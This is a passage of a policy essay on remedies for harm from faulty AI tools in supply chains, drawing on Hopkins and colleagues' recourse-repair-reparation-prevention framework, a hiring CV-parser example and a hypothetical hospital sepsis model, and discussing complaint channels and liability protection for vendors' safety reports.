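A vendor that learns about a fault still has to act on it. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (Hopkins, Struckman and colleagues, 2025) divides the possible responses to harm in AI supply chains into four types. *Recourse* stops the harm, *repair* tries to return the harmed person to their earlier position, *reparation* compensates them, and *prevention* keeps the harm from happening.

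For the faulty parser, recourse would mean employers stop using it. They would repair the harm by reconsidering the 400 applications. If a job had already been filled, repair might be impossible, and the applicant could ask for compensation. The vendor could prevent a recurrence by testing the parser on two-column CVs before each update. The use of a report therefore depends on when it arrives. A complaint in the first week might still get the applicant an interview, while a sample taken three months later would mostly help future applicants.

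Hopkins and colleagues argue that a remedy must be *achievable* and must have *consensus*, meaning that the necessary parties agree to it or are compelled to accept it. They illustrate this with an imaginary hospital that uses a sepsis model from one company and speech-recognition software from another, both connected to a third company's health records platform. An update makes the speech software better on average but worse at medical terms spoken in certain accents. The errors enter patients' records and make the sepsis model less accurate. Several hospitals drop the model, whose vendor may not know that the speech company exists.

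The outcome depends on the market. If one company owns the whole chain, it can trace and repair the fault, but outsiders see little and the company may put its own priorities first. If one company owns the models and another runs the records platform, the platform company can watch for harmful updates, but the hospital may be unable to reject one model without losing the others. In a market of many small companies, the hospital can easily buy a different sepsis model, but the new one may rely on the same speech software.

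To prevent such failures, Hopkins and colleagues suggest that companies disclose updates to one another and test how those updates affect the rest of the chain, and that licensing or purchasing rules could make responsibilities enforceable. Their analysis is a thought experiment based on earlier scholarship, without interviews or field studies, so it can't show how often companies reach agreement. It does show why a complaint sent only to the sepsis vendor might achieve nothing. In hiring, the software vendor is in a similar position to the records platform, since it deals with both the employer and the model developer. It is probably the best first recipient for a complaint, provided it is required to pass on faults it can't repair.

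### Customers that refuse and vendors that fear liability

Employers have reasons to resist most of these proposals. Naming the vendor in a rejection letter makes it easier for applicants to sue, and checking old rejections may reveal mistakes the employer would rather not know about. The benefits also go largely to others. If 50 competing employers use the same vendor and one spends two hours finding a fault, the other 49 benefit without sharing the work.

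The vendor can solve part of this problem by asking every customer for the same small sample and sharing the results with all of them. Each employer then does a fiftieth of the work and learns about faults it could not have found alone. Large customers might still refuse. The UN working group suggests that businesses buying AI work together, because a group has more influence over developers than a single company. A group of employers could demand a complaint channel, but it could just as easily demand to be left alone. This approach would therefore work best where some buyers already worry about discrimination claims.

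Vendors may fear that a collection of complaints will be used as evidence of what they knew. One answer is to protect the report but not the underlying facts. An applicant could not use the vendor's confidential report in court, but could still demand the CV, the score and the test results that the company would have held anyway. The aviation rules are similarly limited. They waive a penalty for an honest mistake but do not excuse a crime or an accident.

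The protection would have to be narrow. In the Workday case, attorney-client privilege kept the results of bias tests from the plaintiffs. If a vendor could label any damaging document a safety report, harmed applicants would lose evidence and might gain nothing in return. A law could therefore require the vendor, in exchange for protection, to investigate the report within a fixed time and warn its other customers if it confirms the fault.
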